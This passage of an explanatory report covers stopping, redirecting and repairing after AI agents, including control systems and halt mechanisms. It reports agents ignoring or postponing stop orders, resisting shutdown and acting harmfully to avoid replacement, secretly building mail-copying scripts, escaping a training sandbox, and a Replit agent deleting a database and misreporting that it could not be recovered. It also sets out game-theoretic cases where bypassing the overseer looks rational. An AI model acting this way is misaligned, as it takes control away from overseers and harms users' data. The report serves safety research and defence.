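Yue's inbox would have been safer if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete. The office manager's limits on the customer database are also permissions, so compaction can't remove them. Her rule about doubtful pairs could be lost in compaction because it exists only in the agent's instructions. She could keep those instructions in a file that the harness reloads into the model's context after every compaction.

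Repeating the instructions won't always keep an agent on task. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI found during a training run in October. An internal research model was writing a document about health and fitness priorities when the harness compacted its context. The summary described the task accurately, yet the agent went looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned, and ended up writing scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address. The scripts never ran, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught them.

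### OpenAI's central halt

A company that runs thousands of agents can't have staff go to each computer to stop them. In *Control Room*, OpenAI describes a central system that tracks jobs using models across its research infrastructure and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. OpenAI gave the same figure in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism:

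1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or has the job paused.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions so that the system doesn't have to check each one again. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

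Control Room is also designed to fail closed. If it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. Disabling the stop system therefore doesn't let the agents carry on, but a fault in this one system can halt a lot of research.

In September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). A halt that worked in 35 seconds would have ended the episode in less than 16 minutes. Making the halt instant would have saved only those 35 seconds, so any larger saving would require faster detection.

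Refusing to run the model doesn't by itself stop a command the agent has already started. A script that deletes 480 files a second keeps running without further output from the model, so a complete halt must also end the processes the agent has launched. Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, starting with those that use its most advanced models. 凤凰网 reports that the company relies on separate arrangements for the models it offers to customers.

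A small office could easily copy the fail-closed part. The harness would check a shared switch before every tool call and refuse the call if the switch was off or unreadable. The office manager could turn the switch off from her phone, and a lost connection would stop the agent instead of leaving it running when she couldn't stop it.

### Changing the task partway through

The harness can stop an agent without the model's help, but it needs the model to redirect one. If the goal changes, the model has to work out which of its plans and earlier actions no longer fit.

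Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well models do this. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. For each task, they used a model to write a flawed opening request and a later message that put it right. The later message was one of three kinds:

- **Addition.** The user supplies a requirement that was missing.
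- **Revision.** The user corrects a mistake, such as a wrong date.
- **Retraction.** The user drops an unnecessary condition.

The researchers first let the agent work through the flawed request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the run and inserted the message after 60% of those actions. The website stayed as the agent had left it, and the agent had to continue from there.

They measured the results with a post-interruption success curve. Let *N* be the number of tasks and *τᵢ* the number of actions the agent takes after the message before it succeeds at task *i*. The success rate within *k* actions is:

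*SR*(*k*) = (number of tasks with *τᵢ* ≤ *k*) / *N*

After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed about 50% of tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. The other models completed between 23% and 44% within 30. Only about one in ten of the tasks Opus 4.5 hadn't finished after 10 actions succeeded with 20 more, so an agent that hasn't adapted soon after a correction probably needs more help rather than more time.

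Some tasks might have succeeded without the message, so the researchers also ran each one without it and judged the result against the final goal. Their counts give these figures for Opus:

| Kind of change | Success without the message | Success with the message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% | 42 points |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | 52 points |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% | 21 points |

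Comparing runs with and without the message shows that a revision made far more difference than a retraction, although Opus seems to handle all three changes about equally well if we look only at the runs with the message. This is because an agent working from a wrong date almost always gets the wrong answer, whereas one with an unnecessary condition may still find the right one. The researchers intended every message to be essential, but the 30% suggests that many of the retractions weren't.

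We can't tell from the 55% success rate how many of the failures were caused by interruptions. Some of the tasks may have been too hard for Opus anyway, and Zou and colleagues don't report how it did with the complete request from the start. The evidence is better that several changes are harder than one. In a further test, where it took three mixed messages to reach the same final goals, Opus succeeded on only 42% of the tasks.

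An agent can acknowledge a change without carrying it out. In one failed run, a user asked for a comparison of walking and driving times to a university, then added that the journey should start from a place called Randyland. The agent acknowledged this but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, it changed the field and had the map recalculate the route.

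It is less clear whether late changes are harder to handle. Opus did better when the message came 80% of the way through the task (57%) than when it came 20% of the way through (47%), perhaps because it could reuse more of its work. Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models do worse with late changes. But their published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website at three of the four timings. This looks like a copying error, so the conclusion needs checking.

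All six models date from 2025, and current ones probably score higher. None of the messages was an order to stop, so InterruptBench doesn't measure whether agents obey one. The results still give the office manager a reason to check an agent's earlier work after she changes its instructions, even if its reply shows that it understood her.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer or act. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of interrupting this reasoning in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*. They gave models mathematics and programming problems, cut the reasoning off at between 10% and 90% of its usual length, inserted a message and let the models continue.

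| Interruption | Characteristic failure | Largest reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reasoning and answer now | "Reasoning leakage": the model carries on reasoning inside its answer | Answers up to ten times as long |
| Hurry up | "Panic": the model abandons its reasoning almost at once | Accuracy falls by up to 30% |
| Here is a change to the problem | "Self-doubt": the model questions the change and may keep to the original problem | Accuracy falls by up to 60% |

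The earlier the researchers ended the reasoning, the worse the answers generally were. On harder problems, the models often continued reasoning in the answer. When they had to start writing code immediately, some continued reasoning in the code comments. Limiting only a model's official reasoning may therefore not save much time, so a harness has to limit the total output.

The requests to hurry did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones some models gave up after a few words and answered wrongly. An office manager who tells an agent at midnight to finish by 5 am instead of 7 may unintentionally get less careful work.

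New facts caused the most trouble, especially when they arrived late in the model's reasoning. In one programming problem, the update said that a jury's scores started at 1, not 0. The model went back and forth over whether the update or the original wording was right, even though its instructions had warned that the user might send updates.

Wu and colleagues found a partial remedy. After the update, they added a short passage in the model's voice, saying that the model had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on two easier sets of mathematics questions and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. With the passage added, models usually needed less reasoning in total than if they had started again.

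However, some doubt about unexpected messages is useful. A model that accepts any text presented as the user's would be vulnerable to prompt injection, and an attacker could copy the reassuring passage word for word. It would be safer for the harness to deliver the user's messages through a channel that text from web pages and customer records can't enter.

The study first appeared in October 2025 and covers only models that anyone can download, several of them small. Companies that sell access to closed models don't let outsiders interrupt the reasoning directly, so Wu and colleagues tried an approximation on a newer closed model, GPT-5.4-Mini, but they don't regard it as a faithful substitute. The test problems also involved no tools, so the models had no half-finished actions to deal with. When an agent does use tools, the harness can often avoid interrupting the reasoning by waiting until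 it finishes, blocking the tool call that follows, and then delivering the message.

### Restarting the overnight job

Suppose that one night the emails can't wait until morning, so the office manager lets the agent send them, using a fixed text that asks customers for their current phone number. At 3.48 am the agent is 60% done, with 120 merges made and 24 emails sent. The manager happens to be awake, checks the log on her phone and sees that the agent has merged two customers with different dates of birth. They are the father and son, who passed her matching rule because they share a name, a family email address and a landline.

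She wants to add that dates of birth must match. If she only sends this as a message, the agent might apply the new rule to the remaining 80 merges and leave the first 120 alone, much as the agent in InterruptBench left the old starting point on the map. She pauses it through the harness instead, then revokes its credential in case anything else is using it. Before the work resumes, somebody has to check the following:

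1. **Whether everything has stopped.** She forbade sub-agents, but the agent may have left a script running, and some harnesses restart a failed job automatically. The database's own log should show no changes under the agent's credential after the stop.
2. **What was in progress.** The harness's log may contain a request with no result. The 121st merge could be half done, or a 25th email could have gone out without the agent receiving confirmation. If the agent simply tries again, that customer will get the email twice. The mail service's sent folder and outgoing queue will show what happened.
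3. **Whether the totals agree.** The database should show 120 merges and the mail service 24 emails. If they don't, she shouldn't rely on the agent's list of what remains.
4. **Which completed merges break the new rule.** A script can list every merge that combined two dates of birth, and any where a date is missing. She will need the backup to separate these records, and should leave the backup untouched until then.
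5. **Who received an email because of a wrong merge.** The fixed text reveals nobody's details, but the father's reply could put his phone number on his son's record.
6. **What has changed since the stop.** A customer may have placed an order or replied to an email, and a colleague who starts early may have edited a record that the agent had already read.
7. **What the agent will be told.** Its plan, its notes and any compacted summary may still contain the old rule.

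For the last of these, starting a new session is safer than resuming the old one. She can give the new agent the complete revised instructions, a fresh list of the remaining pairs, and a new credential that covers only those records. It won't have what the old agent worked out, such as how to treat country codes, so she should check anything useful and copy it across.

At two minutes each, the 96 remaining actions would take 3 hours and 12 minutes, which is exactly the time left before 7 am, so any checking will make the job late. Her instructions already put getting the merges right ahead of finishing, so she can leave the agent stopped, go back to bed and do the checks in the morning. The 16 unsent emails all use the same text, so once she has checked the names, she can send them herself in a few minutes.

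## Building agents that accept being stopped

The office manager's pause works because the harness enforces it and the agent can't change the harness. That won't be true of every agent, since coding agents often have permission to edit settings on the computer they run on. Agents would be safer if they also had no reason to interfere with a stop.

### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid interruption

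Suppose the overnight agent picks the action with the highest expected number of finished merges. It has made 120 of the 200, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will stop it for good. If it carries on as normal, it can expect 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 120 = 192 merges. If it could rule out the stop by giving up two merges, it would finish 198, so it would do that. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so an agent can have a reason to avoid being stopped even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

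Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the opposite disposition its name. A corrigible agent accepts correction from the people responsible for it, which in their definition means that it:

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- doesn't manipulate or deceive those people
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault
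- preserves people's ability to correct it or shut it down, including when it creates other agents.

An ordinary program meets the first condition automatically, because it can't consider doing anything else. The problem arises only when an agent is capable enough to notice that it could influence whether somebody stops it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the coffee argument needs more assumptions than people usually state. An agent may have several goals, and some of them, such as respecting people's wishes, count against resisting. In the example, ruling out the stop gains six merges, so an agent that treated interference as worse than losing six merges would leave the stop alone. This is a fair objection to the claim that nearly every capable agent will resist, but it also means that somebody has to give the agent's goals the right relative weights.

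### Why rewarding an agent for stopping isn't enough

Soares and colleagues tried to find such weights for an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted the agent to shut down when somebody pressed the button, to neither prevent nor cause a press, to build only sub-agents that would also shut down when it was pressed, and otherwise to do its job.

Rewarding an agent for shutting down gives it the wrong incentive if the reward is too small or too large. If the agent has 80 merges left and the reward is worth less to it than those merges, it still does better by avoiding shutdown. If the reward is worth more, the agent has a reason to get itself stopped, perhaps by behaving badly enough that somebody presses the button. A more refined method, utility indifference, sets the reward equal to what the agent would have expected to gain by continuing, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing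 a shutdown.

Soares and colleagues found two faults in the version they analysed. First, the agent loses nothing when a shutdown goes badly, so if it has written the software that controls heavy machinery on a building site, it won't make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machinery stops too. Second, the agent can have a reason to cause its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that simply watching is worth 5. If it arranges to be shut down whenever the coin lands tails, it keeps running only after heads, which is worth 10, and the compensation gives it 10 for the shutdowns as well.

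*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward of the standard kind can meet all five requirements in every setting. It proposes separate objectives in strict order, so the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety objectives. The office manager's instructions apply a simple form of this by putting the protection of customers' details ahead of finishing the job.

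### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the agent unsure of what the person wants, so that an order to stop tells it something useful. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this with one human, one robot and one proposed action. The action is worth *U* to the human, who knows this value. The robot knows only how likely each possible value is, and its score is whatever the human's turns out to be. It moves first and has three options:

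1. It can act immediately, bypassing the human. This is worth *U*.
2. It can propose the action and wait. The human either allows the action, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
3. It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

A human who always chooses correctly allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(*U*, 0). If the robot decides alone, it has to choose before anyone uses the true value, so the best it can get is the larger of its average estimate and 0. Writing E for the average:

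E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is strictly larger whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so waiting is then better than both other options.

Suppose an agent is about to send a batch of emails. Sending them is worth +10 to the office manager with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

- Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she stops the harmful batch.

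Now suppose that she makes mistakes, stopping a good batch with probability *e* and allowing a bad one with the same probability. Deferring is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. If an agent expects her to be wrong more often than that, it will estimate that ignoring her serves her interests better.

The limit gets stricter as the agent becomes more confident. Keeping the same two values and changing only the probabilities gives:

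| Agent's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Deferring pays while her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain it is right gains nothing by giving its overseer a chance to stop it, and loses something if the overseer ever makes a mistake. Refusing to be stopped is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent that is wrongly certain will also refuse to let an adult stop it.

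The kind of mistake the overseer makes matters too. The testers in Anthropic's approval study let through about 86% of dangerous commands. If the office manager let through the same share of bad batches but never refused a good one, deferring would still be worth about 4.5, slightly more than acting, because she would stop a few of the bad ones. If she also refused more than about 7% of good batches, the agent would do better without her. In this model, an agent has little reason to avoid an inattentive overseer who approves nearly everything, but much more reason to avoid one who often stops good work.

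### What the game leaves out

In the game, getting a reply from the human loses nothing. In the email example, deferring to a perfect overseer gains 4, so the agent should act without waiting if a delay until 7 am would lose more than 4. The human is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might do better to prevent the human from stopping it, learn more and then decide for itself.

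A designer also can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible. The paper shows that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the agent less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The most damaging objection is that the agent itself may contain errors. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programming mistake has a 10% chance of reversing a sign in the agent's account of what the human values. In half of those cases, the agent takes an action that loses the human 50 units of value. This 5% chance of losing 50 is an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the human can gain at best. People most need an off switch when the agent is wrong about their interests, but adding one doesn't help here. The faulty agent treats it as certain that continuing is good, so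 an order to stop doesn't change its estimate.

In Carey's example, making the agent shut down on command, whatever it calculates, restores a positive value of 0.9. This stops working if the agent can avoid situations where the command applies. Carey therefore prefers to rely on one small, verified piece of software rather than a complete and correct description of human values. The practical version is a harness that the agent can't alter.

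Even a perfectly rational human may know less than the agent. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an agent with some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and the code has these values if it runs:

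| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human can't tell which kind of code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Both of them therefore do best when the agent sometimes bypasses her.

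The agent could fix this by telling her which kind of code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can communicate everything it observes, it can always leave the decision to her. But in some of their examples, giving the human more information or allowing only limited communication makes the agent defer less. The office manager therefore has another reason to ask for the evidence behind a proposed merge instead of only a yes-or-no request.

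### Learning from being interrupted

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the paper's example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward. These interruptions lower the average reward for working outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its owners would prefer it to go out.

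Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat the interruption as a temporary change to the robot's behaviour rather than a feature of the world. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether an agent learns this depends on how it updates its estimates.

Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the agent's estimate of the long-term value of action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the agent receives a reward *r*, finds itself in a new situation *s′*, and moves its estimate towards a target. In the targets below, *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight:

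- **Q-learning:** *r* + *γ* × the highest *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) of any action *a′* available next
- **Sarsa:** *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) for the action *a′* that the agent actually takes next

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced shutdown is worth 0. If somebody then shuts the robot down, Q-learning still uses the 1, because carrying the box was the best action available. Sarsa uses the 0, so it gradually learns to avoid going outside. Q-learning is called off-policy because it can learn about the best behaviour while the agent does something else. Sarsa is on-policy, but Orseau and Armstrong show that it becomes safely interruptible if its target uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

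The proof for Q-learning holds only if the environment has finitely many situations, the agent can get from any of them to any other and keeps trying every action, and the reward describes the task correctly. The agent must also ignore some interruptions early on, or it might never explore enough. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the stop button works 90% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 99% after 10,000. That reliability may be acceptable for a robot sorting boxes, but not when the first mistake could be irreversible.

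Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safe in the same way. Developers commonly train language models with such methods, so the theorem offers little assurance about the agents in this story. It also doesn't cover scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown every night at 2 am, where people would want the agent to take the stop into account and leave its work in good order.

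### Whether language models stop when told to

Researchers have no theorem to rely on, so they have to test the models. The largest recent test is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted an order to stop and observed what a model did next. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance. The order took six forms, including a plain request, a notice that the task had been cancelled and a warning that the budget was nearly used up. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its authorised operator.

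In 63,000 trials, seven models failed to comply with stop orders 0.8% of the time on a set of software repairs, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks), and 1.4%, or about one order in 70, on recordings of real developers' sessions.

The researchers also ran the two benchmark sets with no signature or named operator. In a third test, they planted a stop order in files and other data that the agent read during its work, where the right response was to ignore it. Here are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

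| Model | Didn't stop, signature available | Didn't stop, no signature | Wrongly stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

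A model that readily obeys orders to stop also tends to obey strangers when it can't check who sent the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine orders but also most of the planted ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted orders and almost a quarter of the genuine ones. Signatures seem to help, but the runs that offered them also named a trusted operator and reminded the model that it could check, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference.

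Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. The most common reason given in these sessions, in 26% of cases, was that the task came first. When a budget warning told Kimi K3 to stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In all three sets, non-compliance was lowest when the model was told that the task had been cancelled. This fits the coffee argument, since a cancelled task leaves the agent with nothing to finish.

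Some of these failures are milder than they sound. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses from developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. But each trial recorded only a reply, so a model that agreed to stop hadn't necessarily ended everything it had started. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models, acting as judges, easily identified the benchmark transcripts as tests, but rated the developers' sessions about as likely to be tests as transcripts of real use. Biyani and colleagues didn't test whether a model would try to keep people from ordering a stop.

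### The dispute over why models resist

An earlier experiment, by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, produced much higher rates of resistance. According to Thorstad, thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over literally anything else.

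Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, think these models were confused about their instructions. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment and found that the model often mistook the shutdown notice for part of the puzzle. When they stated clearly that complying with the shutdown took priority, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. All the models also complied when the shutdown was due only after the task was finished. The researchers don't rule out a drive for self-preservation, but they conclude that this environment can't provide good evidence of one.

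In the discussion below their post, one reader objected that this explanation describes exactly what people worry about. A model that resists shutdown because it would be unable to finish its task is following the coffee argument, whether or not it has any lasting wish to survive. A clear instruction can block that reasoning in one situation, but nobody can list every situation in advance. A defender of the DeepMind analysis replied that it matters whether a model takes a goal from its instructions or carries it from task to task. If the goal comes from the instructions, people can add a rule that stopping always takes priority. The two disagree mainly about whether such rules will keep working as models get better at long tasks.

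Other experiments are harder to explain as a conflict with the task. The same discussion quotes an Anthropic study of simulated companies, in which most models acted harmfully to avoid replacement even when they had no explicit goal and their replacement had the same aims. Anthropic couldn't tell how much a drive for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up each contributed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a disagreement over the role of prompts. A Google DeepMind team found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished once prompts stopped emphasising the goal, and noted that businesses hardly ever write such prompts. But Dawn Song, whose team found models interfering with the shutdown of other models, said the team's prompts contained no such emphasis.

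Biyani and colleagues' results fall between the two positions. Models rarely failed to comply when the instructions were clear and the sender was verifiable, as the DeepMind explanation predicts. But some models verified an order and still put the task first, so ambiguous instructions can't fully explain non-compliance. None of this shows that future models will resist when the stakes are very high. Thorstad points out that Schlatter and colleagues' task involved no significant harm, and that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of resistance.

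### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. Models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how they should behave) and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A model therefore doesn't have to agree that stopping is for the best before it stops. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* also rules out avoiding shutdown as a goal in itself. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and kept models subject to human oversight.

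Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company wants from Claude. It asks the model not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object openly but may not resist through deception or sabotage. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) calls for the company to check its most advanced models for signs that people could no longer reliably direct, modify or shut them down.

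These documents state aims, and only tests can show how far a model meets them. With signatures available, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in at most 0.3% of trials in each of the three sets, which is close to what their developers ask for. Fable 5's 23% failure rate without signatures is harder to judge, because a model that should accept correction from the right people has some reason to ignore an unsigned order that could have come from anyone. Biyani and colleagues did not test any of Microsoft's models.

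The office manager could apply these findings by adding to her instructions: "If I tell you to stop, stop at once, even if the job is unfinished. That counts as doing the job properly." Her stop order should also carry a signature that the agent can check. She should still keep the pause in the harness, because it has to work even when the agent is sure that she is wrong.

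## Undoing what an agent has done

At 8 am the office manager returns to the job she stopped in the night. Suppose that 9 of the agent's 120 merges combined the records of two different people, and that 3 of its 24 emails reached the wrong person. She doesn't know these numbers yet and has to work them out before she can repair anything.

### The order of repair

1. **Contain the damage.** Halting the agent is only part of this. She also has to hold any emails still in the queue and keep customers' replies from updating records that may be wrong.
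2. **Preserve the record.** She copies the harness's log, the database's log, the sent folder and the database in its present state.
3. **Establish what happened.** She works from those copies and treats the agent's own summary as a claim to check.
4. **Restore.** She puts back whatever the company can put back.
5. **Notify the people affected.** They need to know what went wrong, what the company has corrected and whether they have to do anything.
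6. **Check the result.** Repairs can introduce mistakes of their own.

She copies everything before restoring because a restore can overwrite the damaged data, which is the best evidence of what the agent did. She can sometimes notify people before the repair. If the emails had contained bank details, for example, she would need to warn the customers first, because they could act at once.

### The Replit deletion

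In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent then deleted the production database, which held the live data, and gave him false information about what he could recover. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

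The agent told him that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that a rollback was impossible, but he got the data back. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, while the software engineer Vanlightly describes an ordinary rollback. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already explained how to restore a project and its database to an earlier checkpoint.

SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have invented an answer. Either way, Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed the agent. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

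The Stack was sceptical about parts of the story because Lemkin hadn't published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and "production" seemed a grand word for a quickly built pet project. These doubts affect how much of the blame belongs to the agent, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed both the deletion and the existence of backups.

SaaStr reports that Masad announced several changes within 72 hours:

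- separate databases for development and live use, with the agent limited to the development one by default
- a better system for restoring earlier versions
- a planning mode, in which the user can talk to the agent without letting it change anything
- access for the agent to Replit's documentation, so that it could give correct advice about recovery.

Separating the databases was the most important change, because it would have kept the agent away from the live data whether or not it obeyed the freeze. SaaStr thought the planning mode still wasn't an enforceable freeze.

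### How often the damage is permanent

Many users have been less lucky than Lemkin. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, written between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" means running an agent with no permission prompts.) Of these reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that had not yet harmed anyone.

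The researchers studied the consequences in the first two groups, 207 reports in all. Where the report made clear whether the user could recover, the results were:

| Outcome | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Easy to recover | 31% |
| Recoverable with substantial effort | 29% |
| Partly lost for good | 17% |
| Completely lost | 23% |

The agent usually did not help people discover the damage. Of the cases where the reports recorded its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, gave a false account of events in 11%, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%.

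The proportion of cases with permanent losses, 40%, is probably higher than for accidents in general, because people are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a file they quickly restored. But people don't report losses they never notice, and 10% of the users whose reaction was known noticed the harm only later.

### Snapshots and later work

A snapshot saves the state of files or data so that they can be restored later. Version control systems such as Git keep a history of each file in a software project. Either can reverse an edit or a deletion if it includes the affected data and the agent can't damage the snapshot or history.

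Git is often an inadequate backup. Zhong and colleagues point out that it tracks only selected files inside a project, and that people often exclude large files and those containing passwords. But 42% of the harmful cases involved something outside the project. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent with access to the project can delete. A backup is much safer where the agent has no permission to write.

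Restoring an agent is also different from restoring its surroundings. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the agent's context as always reversible and the outside world as only partly reversible. If the office manager returned the agent to its state at 11 pm, the agent would have no record of the 24 emails and might send them all again.

Restoring the whole database backup, by contrast, would undo too much. Suppose customers placed 14 orders overnight and a colleague has since corrected two addresses. The restore would undo the 9 wrong merges, but it would also erase the 14 orders, the two corrections and the 111 good merges.

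Replit's current recovery system has the same limitation. It keeps a continuous history of the live database, for seven days by default, and the user can restore the database to any second in that period. But according to Replit's documentation, a restore replaces all the live data, and afterwards the user can go further back but not forward again. Users can look through the old data before deciding whether to restore it, without changing anything.

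The office manager should do the same. She can load the backup as a separate database, find the 18 original records behind the 9 wrong merges and copy only those into the live database. But if the father or the son placed an order at 6 am, the order is attached to their merged record, and nothing in the backup shows whose it is. She will have to check the name on the payment or ask them.

### Holding changes until somebody accepts them

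Repair is much easier if the agent's changes haven't taken effect yet. Staging means keeping them apart from the real data until somebody accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, the part of a computer's software that stores and organises files, which does this for everything an agent changes. It is called YoloFS and has three main features:

- **Staging.** The agent works with what look like the real files, but its changes are stored separately. Only the user can make them permanent.
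- **Snapshots.** After each command, the agent gets a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state. YoloFS keeps the abandoned versions, so going back doesn't destroy the evidence.
- **Permissions.** Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a file that no existing rule covers.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in 8.

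In the other 3 tasks, Claude Code saw the changes and accepted them as normal. For example, a script copied a project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of the job. The real files were still safe because the changes needed the user's approval, so Zhong and colleagues count harm as prevented in all 11 tasks. But they didn't test whether users would spot these 3 changes, and users tired of approving changes might well accept them.

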